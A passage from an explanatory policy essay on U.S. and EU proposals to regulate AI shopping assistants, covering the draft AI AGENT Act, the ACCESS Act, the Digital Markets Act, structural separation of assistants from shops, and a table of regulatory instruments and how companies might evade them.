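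Goodman also worries that some of the draft, especially the registration rule, may assume a more independent FTC than now exists, because in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. A president who disliked an assistant's political coverage could pressure commissioners to remove its provider from the register, which would shut it out of every large platform at once. Fukuyama proposed middleware to prevent anyone from holding that sort of power. Zuckerman and Brickman also want the FTC to regulate middleware, so their proposal has the same problem. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring a court order before the FTC removed a provider, or by dropping registration for agents that read but don't buy.

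These arguments concern a bill that Congress has not yet passed. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and Warner is the only sponsor listed in the record of the introduced bill. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Warner would have to reintroduce it.

### Older bills and a European law

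Warner has tried something similar since 2019, when he introduced the first ACCESS Act. The 2025 version applies to communications platforms that earn money from user data and have more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. It would make them transfer a user's data to a competitor at her request and let people on competing services communicate with their users. It would also let a user appoint an agent to manage her content and settings, which is very close to the Stanford group's idea.

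The AI AGENT Act keeps the ACCESS Act's provision for an agent and halves the size threshold. It extends the right from communications to shops, finance and AI, and adds the ban on waivers, but it drops the duty to transfer data. That omission matters for assistants because their memory makes them hard to leave. Adding "artificial intelligence services" to the ACCESS Act's transfer rule might do more for competition between assistants than the new bill. The ACCESS Act has had broader support, with Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal as co-sponsors in 2025, but Congress has still not passed it.

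A competition bill has even more support. Charles Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) in June with Amy Klobuchar and four other senators from both parties. The Miami Herald reports that the bill would stop large platforms from discriminating against outside services, and that earlier versions failed amid strong opposition from the technology industry. Industry groups publicly opposed this version before it was officially announced, arguing that it would hurt consumers and single out successful businesses.

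The European Union already has a law of this kind, the Digital Markets Act of 2022. Companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers must let other companies' products work with some of theirs, and they may not rank their own products above similar ones from rivals. The AI AGENT Act has no general ban on platforms favoring their own products. However, the European law doesn't require agents to be loyal to their users or outside agents to register.

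The law lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but its duties apply only to the services the Commission names for each company. Google's obligations for its search engine therefore don't automatically extend to Gemini, which explains the request, mentioned earlier, that the Commission bring chatbots under the law. Goodman notes that even where the duties clearly apply, the Commission has struggled to enforce the interoperability rules against Meta and Apple. Gatekeepers know their own systems better than officials do, and they can comply slowly.

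### Separating the assistant from the shop

A regulator could forbid conflicts of interest so that it doesn't have to judge an assistant's conduct. This approach is called structural separation, and one version is the ProMarket proposal to stop social networks from running their own recommendation algorithms. For assistants, it would bar a provider from owning a shop whose products its assistant recommends, and perhaps from taking money from sellers.

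Congress imposed a similar rule on railways in 1906. Some railways owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over that of the mines that depended on them, so the rule forbade them to carry most goods they had produced themselves. Three years later the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still own shares in a separate coal company and carry its coal, which removed much of the rule's effect. A rule for assistants could be weakened in the same way. If Amazon moved Alexa for Shopping into a company it owned 40% of, the new company would still have nearly as much reason to favour Amazon's heaters.

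Regulators can verify separation because ownership and payments leave records, whereas a preference trained into a model may leave none. Restrictions on ownership should also raise fewer free-speech problems than rules about answers, because they don't regulate what an assistant says. The main objections are that separation could make assistants less useful and reduce their funding. Amazon's assistant is useful partly because it has access to a customer's purchase history and can place orders, and a separate company would need the access rights in the AI AGENT Act to match it. A ban on payments from sellers would also end the ads that help pay for ChatGPT's free plan.

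A narrower ban would keep most of the benefit. It could allow labelled ads beside an answer but forbid any payment that depends on which product the answer recommends. The woman would still see an ad for heater B, but the provider would no longer earn $12 for putting B in its advice. Regulators could check compliance by reading contracts, without having to decide which heater was better for her.

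All these rules address commercial interests, not poor searches or blocked crawlers, and each depends on a regulator being able to observe something different.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a regulator must be able to observe | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access mandate | Large platforms, perhaps including large assistants | Whether outside agents get the same functions and speed as users and the platform's own agent, and why it refuses some | Set security standards that its own agent meets easily, or let appeals drag on |
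| Loyalty duty | Providers of agents | Payments to the provider, the options the agent considered, and which of them suited the user best | Call the assistant a feature and not an agent, or build the preference into training or the search index |
| Disclosure | Anyone paid to influence an answer | Contracts, and whether the label appears where users will see it | Use a vague label on every answer, or favour its own products, which involves no payment |
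| Separation | Companies that own both an assistant and a platform, or that take money from the sellers they rank | Ownership, contracts and sources of revenue | Keep a large minority stake, or disguise a commission as a licence or research fee |
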